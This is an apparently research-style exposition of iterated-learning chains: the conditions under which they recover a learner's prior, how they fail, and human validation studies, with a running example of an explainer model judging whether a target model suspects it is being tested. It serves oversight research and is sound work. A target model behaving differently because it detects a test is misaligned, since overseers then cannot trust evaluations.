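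The method works only if a joint distribution exists. Casella and George give a counterexample in which $x$ is drawn from an exponential distribution with rate $y$, then $y$ from one with rate $x$, with no upper limit on either. Each of these distributions is valid, but the only candidate for the overall distribution of $x$ is proportional to $1/x$, which adds up to infinity, so the chain never settles. It does settle if both numbers have an upper limit. A chain about lifespans is safe because everyone expects lifespans to be limited, but a chain about an open-ended quantity might not be.

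Programmers use the same loop to look for bugs in samplers. In the Geweke test, described in *Testing MCMC code* (2014), they write down a prior, alternate between running the sampler and simulating data, and compare the results with direct draws from the prior. In one example, a typing error makes the noise variance 2% too large, and the alternation amplifies the error. The test can't show where the bug is. Researchers can't make this comparison for a chain of explainers, because they can't draw directly from an explainer's prior. If the chain settles on the wrong distribution, the result looks just like a correct one, so they have to check the conditions of the proof separately.

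### The conditions

According to the entry on iterated learning in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, chains exactly reproduce the learners' priors only "in some restricted cases". The proof requires four conditions, and without them a chain may settle on something other than the prior or not settle at all.

**The learners share a prior.** They must consider the same hypotheses and give them the same probabilities. This is doubtful for a group of people but easier to arrange with a language model, since every link can use the same weights and prompt. Each link also needs a fresh context. Chazelle and Wang (2016) point out in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain fails if one person plays all the learners, because that person remembers the earlier rounds.

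**Each learner samples from its posterior.** After reading the cue, a copy of the explainer must choose "suspects" about 66% of the time and "does not" the other 34%, rather than always choosing the likelier hypothesis. Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4's temperature to 1 for this reason. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the model draws each token, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. But drawing tokens from unchanged probabilities is sampling from a posterior only if those probabilities reflect the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling whether a model samples its answers or decides deterministically.

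**The data must come from the likelihood that the learner assumes.** If descriptions contain the cue 90% of the time under "suspects", the next reader has to assume the same 90% when interpreting them. A model that writes and reads its own messages might use different probabilities for the two tasks. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by producing the data themselves. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, 2023) asked people to fill in missing friendships in a small network, hid a random part of each answer, and gave the rest to the next person. The researcher then knows the rule that produced the data, but the learner still has to assume the same rule. In the lifespan chain, GPT-4 would have to treat every age up to the man's death as equally likely. The condition would fail if it assumed instead that people usually ask about old men.

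**Every hypothesis is reachable from every other.** Getting from one to another may take several links, but the probability can't be zero. If the cue always appeared under "suspects" and never under "does not", each copy would repeat the previous verdict and the chain would stay where it started. Any overlap between the messages that the two hypotheses produce is enough to prevent this. Convergence would also fail if the chain switched back and forth in a fixed cycle, but this can't happen if learners sample from the posterior, because there is always some chance of drawing the same hypothesis again.

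The learners only have to act as if they used Bayes' rule; they don't have to work through it internally (Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein, 2009, *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*). *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners trained by gradient descent, without explicit Bayesian inference, showed similar dynamics. That is some reassurance for language models, but similar dynamics don't guarantee that the end point is exactly the prior.

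### How quickly the start loses its influence

In the example, the shrink factor of 0.425 comes from the prior and the two cue probabilities. Call the prior $p$, the cue's probability under "suspects" $a$ and its probability under "does not" $b$. The cue then has an overall probability of $c = pa + (1-p)b$, and the shrink factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)^2}{c(1-c)}$$

The share of the starting hypothesis's influence that survives each generation is the squared correlation between hypothesis and cue. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) gives the general rule for chains that alternate between two draws, which uses the largest correlation that any assignment of numbers to the hypotheses and data can produce. The start matters for longer when each message reveals more about its writer's hypothesis.

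Noisier messages therefore speed up convergence. If the cue probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the shrink factor would be 0.034, and a single link would remove almost all of the starting point's influence. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the factor would be 0.953, and the chain would need about 89 links to get as close to the prior as the original example does in five. Both chains still settle at 0.3, because the cue probabilities cancel out of the proof.

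Griffiths and Kalish found the same in simulations with 260 miniature languages as the hypotheses. They gave half the prior probability to four languages with a regular structure and spread the other half over 256 arbitrary ones. Each learner saw one, three or ten examples of the previous learner's language. Over 10,000 links, the languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted in all three cases. But with ten examples per learner, some regular languages dominated for hundreds of links, so someone watching only part of the chain could have badly misjudged the prior.

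Chazelle and Wang derive a limit on how often a chain can switch hypotheses when each learner sees $m$ independent pieces of data. For the move from "suspects" to "does not", it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.7}{0.3}}\left(\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8}\right)^{m} \approx 0.764 \times 0.707^{\,m}$$

With a single cue, the chain would leave "suspects" at most 40% of the time. Every two extra cues halve that limit, and with ten independent cues it is 2.4%. An explainer's description can easily contain ten cues to the same conclusion, so a chain that passes on whole descriptions could move very slowly.

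The amount of data each learner gets also has to stay fixed. Chazelle and Wang imagine a speaker of Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages, teaching it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another, and so on down a line. If all the lessons are equally long, the learners will eventually be teaching each other English. But if the lessons grow with the logarithm of the learner's place in the line, they can preserve Quenya indefinitely with high probability. Letting the descriptions get longer from link to link would be the equivalent mistake with an explainer.

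A hypothesis made of many separate parts takes longer to lose its starting values. Rafferty and colleagues study languages defined by $n$ yes-or-no settings, where each learner's data reveal all the settings except one, chosen at random. The learner picks the missing setting from its prior, which in their proof treats both values as equally likely. The start has lost all influence once every setting has been missing at least once. This is the puzzle of how many boxes of cereal someone has to buy to collect every coupon, and the expected number is

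$$n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten settings, that is about 29 links. Hiding three settings at a time would cut the number to roughly a third.

Researchers can't use these formulas to calculate in advance how many links a real chain needs, because the speed of convergence depends on the prior they are trying to measure. With the original cue probabilities, the shrink factor is 0.495 for a prior of 0.5 and 0.083 for a prior of 0.03.

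### The prior may be wrong

Suppose that target models suspect a test in only 2% of the cases the explainer will see. The chain in the example still settles at 0.3, because the target can influence the chain only through the first message, and that influence fades. If the true rate were 30%, the chain would produce the same outputs. To find out whether 0.3 is a good prior, we have to compare it with cases where the answer is known from another source.

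The word "prior" can also suggest something more deliberate than the chain measures. Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. In the example, the cue is 4.5 times as likely under "suspects" as under "does not". One cue is enough to make "suspects" the more probable hypothesis for a learner that gives it a prior of 0.3, but a learner that gives it a prior of 0.1 needs two independent cues, because the first raises its probability only to 0.33.

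On this view, the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as limited memory or experience in other domains. For an explainer, the chain combines the effects of pretraining, warm start and prompt into one figure, 0.3, so it can't show how much each contributed.

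## When a chain settles somewhere other than the prior

A chain that breaks one of the proof's conditions usually still settles, but it can settle far from the prior. In the example of the explainer copies, where the cue probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, a chain whose copies sample from their posteriors settles at the prior of 30% for "suspects".

### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

Suppose each copy instead picks whichever hypothesis has the higher posterior probability. After reading the cue, a copy gives "suspects" a probability of 0.659, so it always decides on "suspects". Without the cue it always decides on "does not". The chain therefore leaves "suspects" whenever the cue is missing, which happens 10% of the time, and leaves "does not" whenever the cue appears, which happens 20% of the time. If $x$ is the long-run share of "suspects", the moves in the two directions must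 balance:

$$0.1\,x = 0.2\,(1 - x), \qquad x = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The prior doesn't appear in this calculation. It matters only because it determines which verdict follows from which message, and every prior between 0.18 and 0.89 leads to the same verdicts and so to the same result of two-thirds. With a prior of 0.1, a copy that reads the cue assigns "suspects" a probability of only 0.33. Every copy's verdict is then "does not", and the chain ends at zero.

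Griffiths and Kalish (2007) found the same plateau and jump in a model with two languages. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. By their formula, a chain of learners who pick the more likely language ends up speaking the favoured language about 95% of the time, whether its prior was 51% or 94%. A slight preference can therefore look like near certainty. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths describe this effect for a very small bias towards regular languages in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. According to *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), the same three researchers also showed in 2007 that the exaggeration grows as each learner gets less data. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* warns linguists that the strength of a bias in learners may be unrelated to how strongly it shows in the world's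 languages.

In the two-language model, the chain exaggerates the prior in the right direction, but in the explainer chain, two-thirds of the links are on "suspects" even though the copies favour "does not" by 70 to 30. Unlike the two languages, the two verdicts are not equally noisy. A stray cue under "does not" is twice as common as a missing cue under "suspects", so the chain moves towards "suspects" more easily than away from it.

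An experimenter can detect this by changing the message length. Suppose a message has room for one, two or three independent cues, each with the same probabilities as before.

| Possible cues per message | Copies sample | Copies pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 79% |

With two possible cues, a copy picks "suspects" only if both appear. With three, two are still enough, so "suspects" becomes easy to reach again. The sampling chain stays at the prior throughout.

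### Lowering the temperature

At temperature zero, a language model always writes its most probable next token, and at temperatures between zero and one it writes that token more often than it would at one. Suppose a copy gives its verdict in a single token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities of the two verdicts, so the odds of "suspects" after the cue go from 27:14 to 729:196, or 79%. If only the verdicts are sampled at this lower temperature, the chain settles at 36%.

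But the same temperature normally applies when the copy writes its message, where it raises the cue's probability under "suspects" from 0.9 to about 0.99 and lowers it under "does not" from 0.2 to about 0.06. When both steps use a temperature of 0.5, the chain settles at 18%. Lowering the temperature can therefore move the estimate above or below the prior, depending on which steps it affects.

At temperature zero, a copy that decides on "suspects" always writes the cue and a copy that decides on "does not" never does, so the chain keeps its first verdict. If the number of possible messages is finite, a fully deterministic chain must end in one repeated message or a cycle. This shows up as chains with different starting points that never converge. These percentages can't serve as corrections for real descriptions, which contain many tokens, because sharpening each token separately has a different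 effect from sharpening the probability of a whole description.

### Learners with different priors

Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which each learner hears ten sentences of an invented language, estimates how often a grammatical rule applies, and produces ten sentences for the next learner. Some learners have a weak prior in favour of the rule, as if they had already heard three sentences and two had followed it. Others have a strong prior against it, as if they had heard eleven and only one had followed it. Chains of only the first kind settle at 67% and chains of only the second at 9%, which match their priors. A chain with equal numbers of both settles at 27%, below the 38% average of the two.

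A little algebra explains the 27%. Take a learner with $a$ imagined sentences for the rule and $b$ against it, who hears $n$ real sentences of which a share $m$ follow the rule. On average, the share of its own sentences that follow the rule is

$$\frac{a + nm}{a + b + n}$$

For the mixed chain to stay where it is, the average over both kinds of learner must equal $m$:

$$m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 + 10m}{13} + \frac{1 + 10m}{21}\right), \qquad m \approx 0.27$$

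The ten real sentences make up 10/13 of what a weak learner relies on, but only 10/21 for a strong learner. So the weak learners move from 67% to 36%, while the strong ones move only from 9% to 17%. Longer messages make the imbalance worse. By the same formula, the mixed chain would settle at 35% with one sentence per message and approach 21% as messages get very long.

In another of their simulations, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% had an extreme prior for the rule. The average prior was about 52%, but the rule appeared in almost 80% of the output. When the same learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly all the output followed the rule. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, also modelled mixed chains but found no systematic distortion. Navarro and colleagues think this is because the learners in that study held opposing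 biases of equal strength, which cancelled out.

Navarro and colleagues also built chains from real answers. They asked Americans and Australians who would win the 2016 Australian election, after a friend who had been drinking recommended one of four politicians. Most Americans followed the friend's advice, while Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull regardless of it. In simulated chains, Turnbull became the most common answer even when only 10% to 20% of the people were Australian. The Australians had stronger priors and also knew more, but a confident and ignorant minority would have the same influence.

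If a chain combined several language models to average out their peculiarities, its end point would be weighted towards the prior of whichever model responds least to the messages it receives, and wouldn't describe any one of the models. Running a separate chain for each model avoids this problem and shows how the models differ. Changing the prompt between links can have the same effect as changing the model, because the prompt helps set the prior.

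### Learners that also see fresh evidence

In the original example, the target influences only the first message. Suppose instead that each copy also gets its own new reading of the target. The reading contains the cue with probability 0.9 if the target suspects a test and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the copy treats the message and the reading as independent evidence. The chain then settles at 56% "suspects" for a target that suspects a test and 13% for one that doesn't. A single copy with one reading and no message would average 60% and 17%. So the target keeps its influence however long the chain runs, but the hundredth copy is no better informed than one copy working alone.

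Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, found this both in a mathematical analysis and in an experiment where people learned a relationship between two quantities. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) summarises the experiment's results. When participants received examples made up by their predecessor along with real ones, those at the end of the chain did no better than people who saw only real examples. When participants received everything their predecessor believed, later learners found the correct relationship.

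If a copy passes on only what follows from its verdict, the next copy doesn't learn how confident it was and starts again from a prior of 0.3. When the message includes the copy's probability, the next copy can use that as its prior, so evidence accumulates across readings. After ten readings, nine of which contained the cue, the odds on "suspects" would then be about 40,000 to one.

Whalen and colleagues had participants sort eight blocks into two categories after seeing noisy tests of two, four or six of them, along with how the previous person had sorted all eight. Accuracy improved over the first few generations and then mostly levelled off, as their model had predicted. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) describe how learners can combine their evidence by passing on only their verdicts, if each generation is large.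 Each learner picks a random member of the previous generation, checks that person's verdict against new evidence, and either adopts it or tries someone else. In a very large population, the share of people who hold a belief then equals its posterior probability given all the evidence anyone has seen.

An overseer who can query the target again is in the same position as these learners. New readings of the target keep the explainer's prior from taking over completely, which is good for oversight. They also spoil the measurement of the prior, so a chain meant to measure it must not query the target after the first message. Perfors and Navarro (2014), as summarised by Navarro and colleagues, showed that a chain with input from the world ends up closer to a posterior than to the prior. If chains about different targets settle in different places, like the 56% and 13% above, that is a sign that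 information from the targets is still getting in.

Fresh evidence also doesn't guarantee that a chain corrects its mistakes. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), language models played 56 small games with hidden rules. Each agent in a chain played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight agents, the chain did about as well as a single agent with full memory did after four lives. When a note from one of the two strongest models stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error about half the time and corrected it less than a quarter of the time.

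Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Liu let the writers consult the full record of earlier lives while keeping the 300-character limit. In the games where the two strongest models had lost the most, this recovered 70% of the loss for one and 82% for the other. An overseer who queries a target repeatedly should therefore write each new summary from all the readings collected so far rather than from the last summary.

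### Messages shaped by what is easy to write

Some content survives in a chain because it is easy to write or fits the required format, whatever the learners believe. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, notes that researchers have studied biases in production less than biases in learning. For example, speakers need expressions that listeners can tell apart, which affects the forms they pass on.

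Suppose a length limit removes half of the cues, so that copies write the cue with probability 0.45 under "suspects" and 0.1 under "does not". If the readers allow for this, the verdicts still settle at 30%, but the cue appears in only about 21% of messages, down from 41%. Someone who saw only the messages could easily conclude that the explainer seldom expects a target to suspect a test.

If the readers don't allow for the limit, they treat each missing cue as strong evidence for "does not", and the verdicts settle at 14% "suspects". Overusing the cue as a stock phrase has the opposite effect. If the copies write it with probability 0.95 under "suspects" and 0.6 under "does not", while the readers still assume 0.9 and 0.2, the verdicts settle at 53% "suspects".

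The format of an explanation can also pull a chain away from the explainer's prior. An NLA's verbalizer always has four or five snippets to fill, so a subject that is easy to write a snippet about could appear at every link even if the verbalizer gives it little probability. An experimenter can look for this by changing the length limit or the format and checking that the verdicts stay the same, even though the wording will change.

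### Reading and writing that don't fit together

When readers assume one set of probabilities and writers use another, there may be no joint distribution of verdicts and messages that fits both. With two verdicts and two kinds of message, it is easy to check. For writing, divide the odds of the cue under "suspects" by its odds under "does not". For reading, divide the odds on "suspects" after the cue by the odds without it:

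$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.2/0.8} = 36, \qquad \frac{27/14}{3/56} = 36$$

Before the length limit, the two ratios agree, so a joint distribution exists. The limit changes the writing probabilities to 0.45 and 0.1, which lowers the first ratio to about 7.4. If the readers don't adjust, the second ratio stays at 36 and the chain settles at 14%, even though the readers' prior is still 0.3. The writing probabilities don't contain a prior, so the 14% isn't the writer's prior either. It depends on both writer and reader, and pairing the same reader with a different writer would give another figure.

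Navarro and colleagues describe a jury with this problem. The jurors pass round a notepad for a secret vote, and each can see the dent left by the previous juror's pen. Each juror gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being right based on the trial, and treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is correct 90% of the time. A long chain of such jurors votes for the plaintiff about 67% of the time, although they all share the same prior and sample from their posteriors. They assume a vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, but each juror writes down their own verdict without error. Navarro and colleagues call the jurors miscalibrated because the jurors count the trial evidence twice. An explainer would make a similar mistake if it treated a description by another copy of itself as an independent finding.

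To detect a mismatch, an experimenter can record what each copy reads, decides and writes. In the original example, 90% of the copies that decide on "suspects" have just read the cue, and 90% go on to write it. In the chain where readers ignore the length limit, about 70% of these copies have just read the cue, but only 45% write it. The same comparison detects copies that pick the most likely hypothesis, because all those that decide on "suspects" have just read the cue but only 90% write it.

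### What the end point still shows

If learners pick the most likely hypothesis and the hypotheses produce equally noisy messages, the chain's end point shows the direction of a bias but not its size. When the noise is unequal, even the direction is uncertain, but an experimenter who knows the cue probabilities can narrow down the prior. In the table above, the 67% result with one possible cue implies a prior between 0.18 and 0.89, the 17% result with two cues implies one between 0.05 and 0.64, and the 79% result with three implies one between 0.28 and 0.93. Only priors between 0.28 and 0.64 fit all three results.

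A mixed chain is less informative than a separate chain for each model. When there are only two hypotheses and the learners come in random order, its end point lies between those of the separate chains. If the mixed chain favours "suspects", at least one of the models would do so in a chain of its own, but the result doesn't identify which. With fresh evidence, the gap between chains about different targets shows how much information about the target gets through. A gap of zero would mean the explainer wasn't using its readings.

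When an explainer's reading and writing don't match, we can't take the chain's end point as the explainer's prior. The end point still correctly predicts what the explainer will produce if people use it in the same loop, for example by having it repeatedly summarise its own summaries.

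## Checking the method on people

Nobody can observe whether a person samples from a posterior, so the proof alone doesn't show that a chain of people will return their prior. Researchers can test this by running chains on topics where other evidence shows what people expect. If the chains recover those expectations, researchers have some reason to trust the method with learners whose expectations nobody knows, such as explainers.

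Researchers used chains long before the proof existed. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked someone to study a picture or a story and reproduce it from memory, then gave the reproduction to the next person to study. He concluded that the material fit the participants' biases more closely as the chain went on. But he had not specified those biases in advance, and it is easy to think up a bias afterwards that explains why a story changed.

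*If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* describes a later experiment in which Mesoudi and Whiten tested a theory about how people store knowledge of routine events. Participants passed along descriptions of events such as a visit to a restaurant. They replaced details like opening the door and taking a seat with the statement that the man went to a restaurant, which was not in the original. This fits the theory, but poor memory alone might also have produced the summary, since it is shorter than the details.

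### Lines and categories

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish worked with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky to test their theorem with material simpler than a story. A computer showed each participant a horizontal bar and asked for a vertical bar of the right height. In each of the 50 training trials, it then displayed the correct height, so the participant could learn how one length depended on the other. Participants later took a test without feedback, and their answers became the next person's training examples. The 288 psychology students formed 32 chains of nine people. The first person in each chain was trained on a rising straight line, a falling one, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

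Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended on a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth person. As an independent check, earlier experiments on single learners found that people's first guesses tend to follow a rising line and that people need the least training to learn one.

This check confirms which relationship people favour but not how strongly they favour it. Nobody had an independent estimate of the prior probability of a rising line, and 28 out of 32 chains isn't a good estimate after only nine links. Chains of learners who always picked the most likely relationship would also end on rising lines, even if the learners favoured them only slightly.

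Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used a task that allowed a more detailed check. They drew eight amoebae, one for each combination of round or square, black or white, and large or small nuclei. A "species" was any set of four amoebae, so there were 70 possible species. These fall into six types, and psychologists have known since 1961 how hard each type is to learn.

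Each participant saw two members of a species and picked the whole species from the 15 that contained both. The computer then drew two new examples from the chosen species to show the same participant in a later trial, so one person supplied every link of a chain. Each participant completed six chains of ten links, with unrelated trials mixed in. Each chain started from a different type of species. The table gives the prior that Griffiths and colleagues estimated from people's choices. The last column divides each type's share by the number of species in it.

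| Type | What defines the species | Known difficulty | Number of species | Prior for the type | Prior per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | Easiest | 6 | 68.7% | 11% |
| II | Two features together | Second | 6 | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| III | One feature, with an exception | Middle | 24 | 4.8% | 0.20% |
| IV | One feature, with an exception | Middle | 8 | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| V | One feature, with an exception | Middle | 24 | 7.9% | 0.33% |
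| VI | No two members share more than one feature | Hardest | 2 | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The chains moved towards this distribution from every start, mostly within two or three links. The order of the types matches how hard people find them to learn, except for type VI. Type VI species are the hardest to learn, yet each was about as probable in the chains as a type II species. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the display caused this. The older experiments required people to remember examples, while here the examples and all the candidate species were on the screen together, which could have made the symmetry of type VI easy to see. If that is right, the chain measured what people expect in this task, and a different display would have given a different prior.

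In a second experiment, people saw three examples and chose from five species. The estimates for types I and II were 65% and 20%, close to the first results, as they should be if people sample. The chains also converged more slowly, and some had not converged after ten links. The theory predicts slower convergence when messages reveal more about the hypothesis behind them.

The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the chains at above 0.99 in both experiments, but this is less impressive because Griffiths and colleagues had estimated the model's prior from the same people's choices. They had also dropped 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because a statistical procedure classed them as answering at random rather than following the model, and this could have improved the fit.

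### Lifespans, pharaohs and cakes

The most precise check uses quantities whose real distributions have been recorded. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, designed the experiment that Zhu and Griffiths later adapted for GPT-4. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana questions such as how long a 39-year-old man would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its takings so far. As in the GPT-4 chain, each answer set the upper limit for the next starting value. Each person completed eight chains of 20 questions, one chain per quantity, in mixed order. Each chain began from one of five values, and within one to four questions that initial value no longer had a detectable effect on the answers.

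Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the last ten answers in each chain with the predictions of two theories. In the first theory, people know the real distribution of each quantity and sample their answers from the posterior. In the second, proposed by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, each person remembers only about two cases and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. Someone who remembers men dying at 70 and 89 would predict that a man of 50 will die at 70. The next man in the chain then can't be older than 70, so the answer stays at 70 from then on.

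The table shows how far each theory's predicted distribution was from people's answers, measured as the root-mean-square gap between matching percentiles (smaller is better). It leaves out telephone waiting times and marriage lengths because the researchers had no suitable real distribution for either.

| Quantity | People know the distribution | People remember two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Film earnings (millions of dollars) | 34.6 | 125.2 |
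| Length of poems (lines) | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lifespans (years) | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Reigns of pharaohs (years) | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Length of films (minutes) | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Baking time of cakes (minutes) | 7.0 | 10.9 |

The first theory did much better on film earnings and pharaohs, while the second did slightly better on poems and lifespans. But the second theory predicts that each person will repeat one number, and people's answers rose with the starting value, on average, for all six quantities. This is evidence against the second theory even for poems and lifespans.

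For pharaohs and film earnings, the chains had roughly the right shape but the wrong spread, and for film lengths and baking times the shape was also somewhat off. These mismatches are hard to interpret because the check assumes that people know the real distributions. If people are wrong about how long cakes bake, a chain that works perfectly will reproduce their mistake. Rachel Stephens and collaborators, whose work is the subject of the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs*, also used chains to study which quantities people can predict and what knowledge they use.

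Agreement between the chains and the real distributions is easier to interpret than disagreement, because chains that returned something other than people's expectations would match six unrelated quantities only by a strange coincidence. The experiment also addresses the objection to the category chains that tired participants may drift towards whatever is easiest, since the same people, in the same session, moved towards different distributions for different quantities. Mixing the chains together probably also made it harder for people to remember their earlier answers, and remembering them would break the chain.

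Lewandowsky and colleagues infer both the prior and the way people choose their answers from the same judgments. They point out that a different prior combined with a different way of choosing could therefore produce the same results, so they conclude only that people behave as if they had the right prior and sampled from the posterior.

### Colour words

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, compared colour naming in transmission chains with colour naming in the world's languages. They ran 30 chains of 13 people, in which each person learned between two and six invented colour words. Each participant saw six examples per word, chosen at random from 330 colours, and then labelled all 330. The next person's examples came from these labels. Twenty chains began with the words assigned to colours at random, and the other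 ten began with the colours neatly divided by hue or lightness.

The World Colour Survey provided the check. Its researchers had shown the same 330 colours to speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies and asked for the name of each. To compare two ways of dividing up the colours, $C$ and $C'$, Xu and colleagues used a measure called variation of information:

$$VI(C, C') = H(C) + H(C') - 2\,I(C; C')$$

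$H$ measures how uncertain someone would be about the word for a randomly chosen colour, and $I$ measures how much the word in one system reveals about the word in the other. The result is zero when the two systems group the colours identically, whatever words they use.

In the chains with random starts, the average distance from the surveyed languages fell quickly. From the fourth person onwards, it was statistically indistinguishable from the average distance between the surveyed languages. Any tidy system, in which similar colours share a name, is closer to real languages than a random scatter is. To test whether tidiness alone explained the result, Xu and colleagues rotated the final systems around the colour wheel, which moves their boundaries but keeps them equally tidy. The rotated systems matched the surveyed languages significantly less well, so the chains also reflected something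 about where people divide the colours.

The participants all spoke English, which could also have influenced their labels. In a control experiment, nine people labelled the colours with six English words, and their systems were closer to each other than to the systems the chains produced. So the chains hadn't just reproduced English, though they had moved closer to it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate general human biases from the effects of knowing English.

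This is a good check on the content of the bias, because the survey came from people who had no connection with the experiment. It is a weaker check on whether the chain got the probabilities right, because real languages also depend on what speakers need to communicate and whom they learn from. Even a perfect measurement of people's priors might not match real languages exactly.

### A bias that one learner hardly shows

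*The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) used three experiments to study whether people make inconsistent usage more regular when they hear two words for the same new object, one more often than the other. According to Morgan and Levy (2016), individual learners used the more common word slightly more often than they had heard it. This weak tendency was enough to produce regular languages over a chain of learners.

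An example with invented numbers shows how a chain can reveal such a bias. A learner hears an object named ten times, seven times with one word and three times with another. It estimates how often people use each word by sampling from its posterior, then names the object ten times for the next learner. Its prior is equivalent to $a$ imagined uses of each word. If $a = 1$, the learner initially treats every proportion as equally likely. If $a = 0.05$, it expects people to use one word or the other nearly all the time.

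The learner with no preference has a 5.6% chance of producing the same word all ten times, and the learner that expects one word has an 8.5% chance. An experimenter who counted only such cases would need over a thousand learners of each kind to tell them apart reliably. In a long chain, the share of links that use only one word approaches

$$2\prod_{i=0}^{9} \frac{a + i}{2a + i}$$

which is 18% for learners with no preference and 87% for learners that expect one word. A small chain experiment could easily detect that difference.

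In this example, the prior was strong from the beginning, but ten real uses outweighed it in any single answer. The abstract of Reali and Griffiths's study instead describes weak biases having strong effects. That description fits better if learners pick the most likely hypothesis, because a chain then exaggerates a slight preference. A chain alone can't distinguish a strong prior hidden by the data from a weak one that the chain has exaggerated. The behaviour of single learners confirms the direction of the bias, but researchers can't infer its size from that behaviour without separately testing whether people sample hypotheses or pick the most likely one.

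### When the task shapes the result

In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published two experiments in which people learned made-up words for coloured moving shapes. Each participant studied the words for some of the shapes and then named all of them. Ten people in turn made up a chain. In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn but lost most of their words, so one word came to cover many shapes. In the second, if a participant used one word for several shapes, the researchers allowed only one of those pairings to appear in the next person's lessons. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time parts of words came to stand for parts of the meaning, such as colour or movement.

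The learners were of the same kind in both experiments, so the two results can't both be their prior for languages. The filter broke one of the conditions of the proof, because the learners didn't know that the researchers were leaving out ambiguous words. It changed the languages a lot, even though the participants' task was the same. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* notes a related effect in earlier computer simulations, where the size of the bottleneck, the limited sample of a language that reaches each learner, affected how the language evolved.

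The way people give their answers can also distort a chain. In the experiment reported in *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, people passed on percentages describing the traits of groups by marking them on a line. The percentages tended to fall from one person to the next, for good and bad traits alike. At least part of this fall came from how people use the line, rather than from an expectation that traits are rare. In a control task, participants marked percentages on the same line with no mention of groups or traits, and they placed the low numbers too low. The average error was as much as 6.5 points for numbers between 30% and 40%.

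That control keeps the response format but removes the question, to see whether the answers still drift. It is simple and would suit most chains. The chains about lifespans and pharaohs needed it less, since a fault in the format would probably have shifted all the quantities similarly.

A harder problem is that a pattern could take over a chain for two different reasons. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests that people may find the pattern easy to store, or may guess it when they have forgotten the original. Either could have produced the rising lines. Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly enough to include both, but the difference matters more for an explainer, because an overseer will want to know which claims the explainer makes when it has no information.

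### What people share

The colour chains passed through 13 different people, but the theorem requires every learner to have the same prior. Xu and colleagues could come close to meeting this requirement because their participants all had normal colour vision, spoke English and belonged to the same university community. Two language models may have been trained on much of the same text and still differ in their fine-tuning, warm starts and prompts. The success of the colour chains therefore only weakly supports using a chain that passes through several models. The category and quantity experiments, where each person completed every step of a chain, are closer to a chain that uses one explainer throughout.

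Even with people, the result may depend on whether a chain uses one learner or many. The memory study found that errors were more alike within a person than between people, although it cites an earlier study in which both kinds of chain revealed largely the same biases. *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* argues that chains of different people should explore fewer hypotheses and settle on simpler ones, because people vary in their beliefs and abilities.

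People may also choose their answers in a similar way. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that in many decision tasks, people choose each option with about the probability they assign to it being correct, as sampling from a posterior requires. The close match for everyday quantities depends on this habit or an equivalent one. A language model might not have it, so the human results can't replace a test of how the model chooses its answers.

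The strongest human checks also involve answers that are easy to count, such as a number of years or a choice from a list. Explainers, however, write sentences, and nobody has a record of how probable people or models find every possible sentence. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that chains of written stories favour negative over positive information and details that fit a stereotype over those that don't. These results show the direction of a bias but don't include probabilities to compare with a known prior.

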